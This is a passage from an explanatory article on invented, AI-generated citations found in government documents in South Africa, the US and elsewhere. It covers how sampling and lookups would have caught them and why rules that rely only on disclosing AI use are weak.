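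The department had a point, because deleting a reference that supports no sentence doesn't change any argument. But its defence also means that the reference list was never the evidence for the policy, so readers still need to know what the evidence was.

Malatsi told MPs that much of the draft AI policy's content had not been widely contested before News24's report. This is weak evidence of its quality, since the draft had been open to comment for only about two weeks. Technology investor Stafford Masie had already criticised it for putting governance ahead of investment in infrastructure, a criticism that does not depend on whether all 67 references were real.

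False references matter most when a decision depends on the evidence they are supposed to provide. In the American case, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required every grantee to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. By law, 75% of the programme's money must go to approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. HHS acknowledged in its notice a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, so it needed research showing that such teaching worked.

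Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that HHS was entitled to its own views on teen pregnancy, but not to impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants. He called references that do not exist, or do not support the claim, a hallmark of AI-generated citations. That suspicion is reasonable, but HHS would have lacked the necessary evidence regardless of who or what wrote the references. The false references do not show whether teaching body literacy works.

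### Checks that would have caught the errors

An official could have found South Africa's six false references by searching for each title and checking the journal's table of contents for the cited year. At three minutes each, checking all 67 references would have taken less than three and a half hours.

Checking even a sample of the references would probably have exposed the problem. With six false references among 67, a random sample of ten has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 20 has an 89% chance. A single invented work is reason enough to check the whole list. In the ENISA report, where 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have had about a two-thirds chance of including at least one.

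The other documents needed slightly different checks:

- **US children's health report:** search for the titles, compare authors and journals with the originals, and look for chatbot tags in the links.
- **Deloitte's two reports:** look up every reference. For the Australian report, also open the source of each quotation and search for the exact words.
- **ENISA's reports:** open every link and compare the page with the footnote.
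- **Home Affairs white paper:** compare the reference list with the text. More than 100 entries that the text never cites would have stood out before anyone looked them up.
- **Teen-pregnancy notices:** look up the references, then read the articles.

Finding the problem in the last case required reading the articles. A careful assistant who found one of the misattributed articles might have corrected only the journal's name. The reference would then have passed every check of its details and still been misleading. One of the real articles was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions. Correcting the reference would have replaced an obvious error with the subtler kind that RAND tested, in which someone misjudges what a real report supports.

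Software can do some of this work. George points out that academic publishers already screen references on a large scale, and proposes that governments require similar audits of the research they commission. A program that searches databases of journal articles will miss some real government reports, laws and local studies, so a person should follow up each failed search before calling the source invented.

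Programs that detect AI-written text are much less useful for finding invented sources. They estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, but a person can include an invented reference in a paragraph she wrote herself.

### Disclosure rules

South Africa's communications department has introduced an internal policy on responsible AI use. Officials told MPs that it would set formal expectations for disclosing AI use, checking the results and holding people accountable for them. The department does not treat AI use itself as misconduct, and Malatsi considers it unethical only when staff fail to declare it.

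According to iAfrica, after the Newfoundland and Labrador case the Canadian government began requiring contract bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning". It can assess the risks before or after awarding the contract. ASSAf (2026), South Africa's academy of science, has called for more transparency, scientific rigour and expert oversight in AI policy.

Rules that rely on disclosure are weak because the people most likely to skip a check may also skip the declaration. iAfrica cites UNESCO-backed research that found about 58% of South African content creators used generative AI but only 33% consistently disclosed it. Officials who have just seen two colleagues suspended may be no more open about their use. Jordan-Dyani also wants stronger verification, so that the department does not depend on staff declaring what they used.

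A record of who opened each source and which page supports the claim would be more useful than a general statement that "AI assisted with this document", which would not have helped a reader find the six false references. An official could complete this record in a few minutes for a real article, but would have to leave it blank or lie if the article did not exist.

The South African panel now has to repair the withdrawn draft. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) lists the panel's tasks, which include recommending "verified, published sources to replace fictitious citations". This could repeat the original mistake with real papers. If the panel starts from a claim and looks for a paper that agrees with it, the paper will have played no part in deciding whether the claim is true. The panel can also recommend changing or removing policy positions. It should begin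 by asking what the research shows on each point, and recommend dropping any claim the research does not support.
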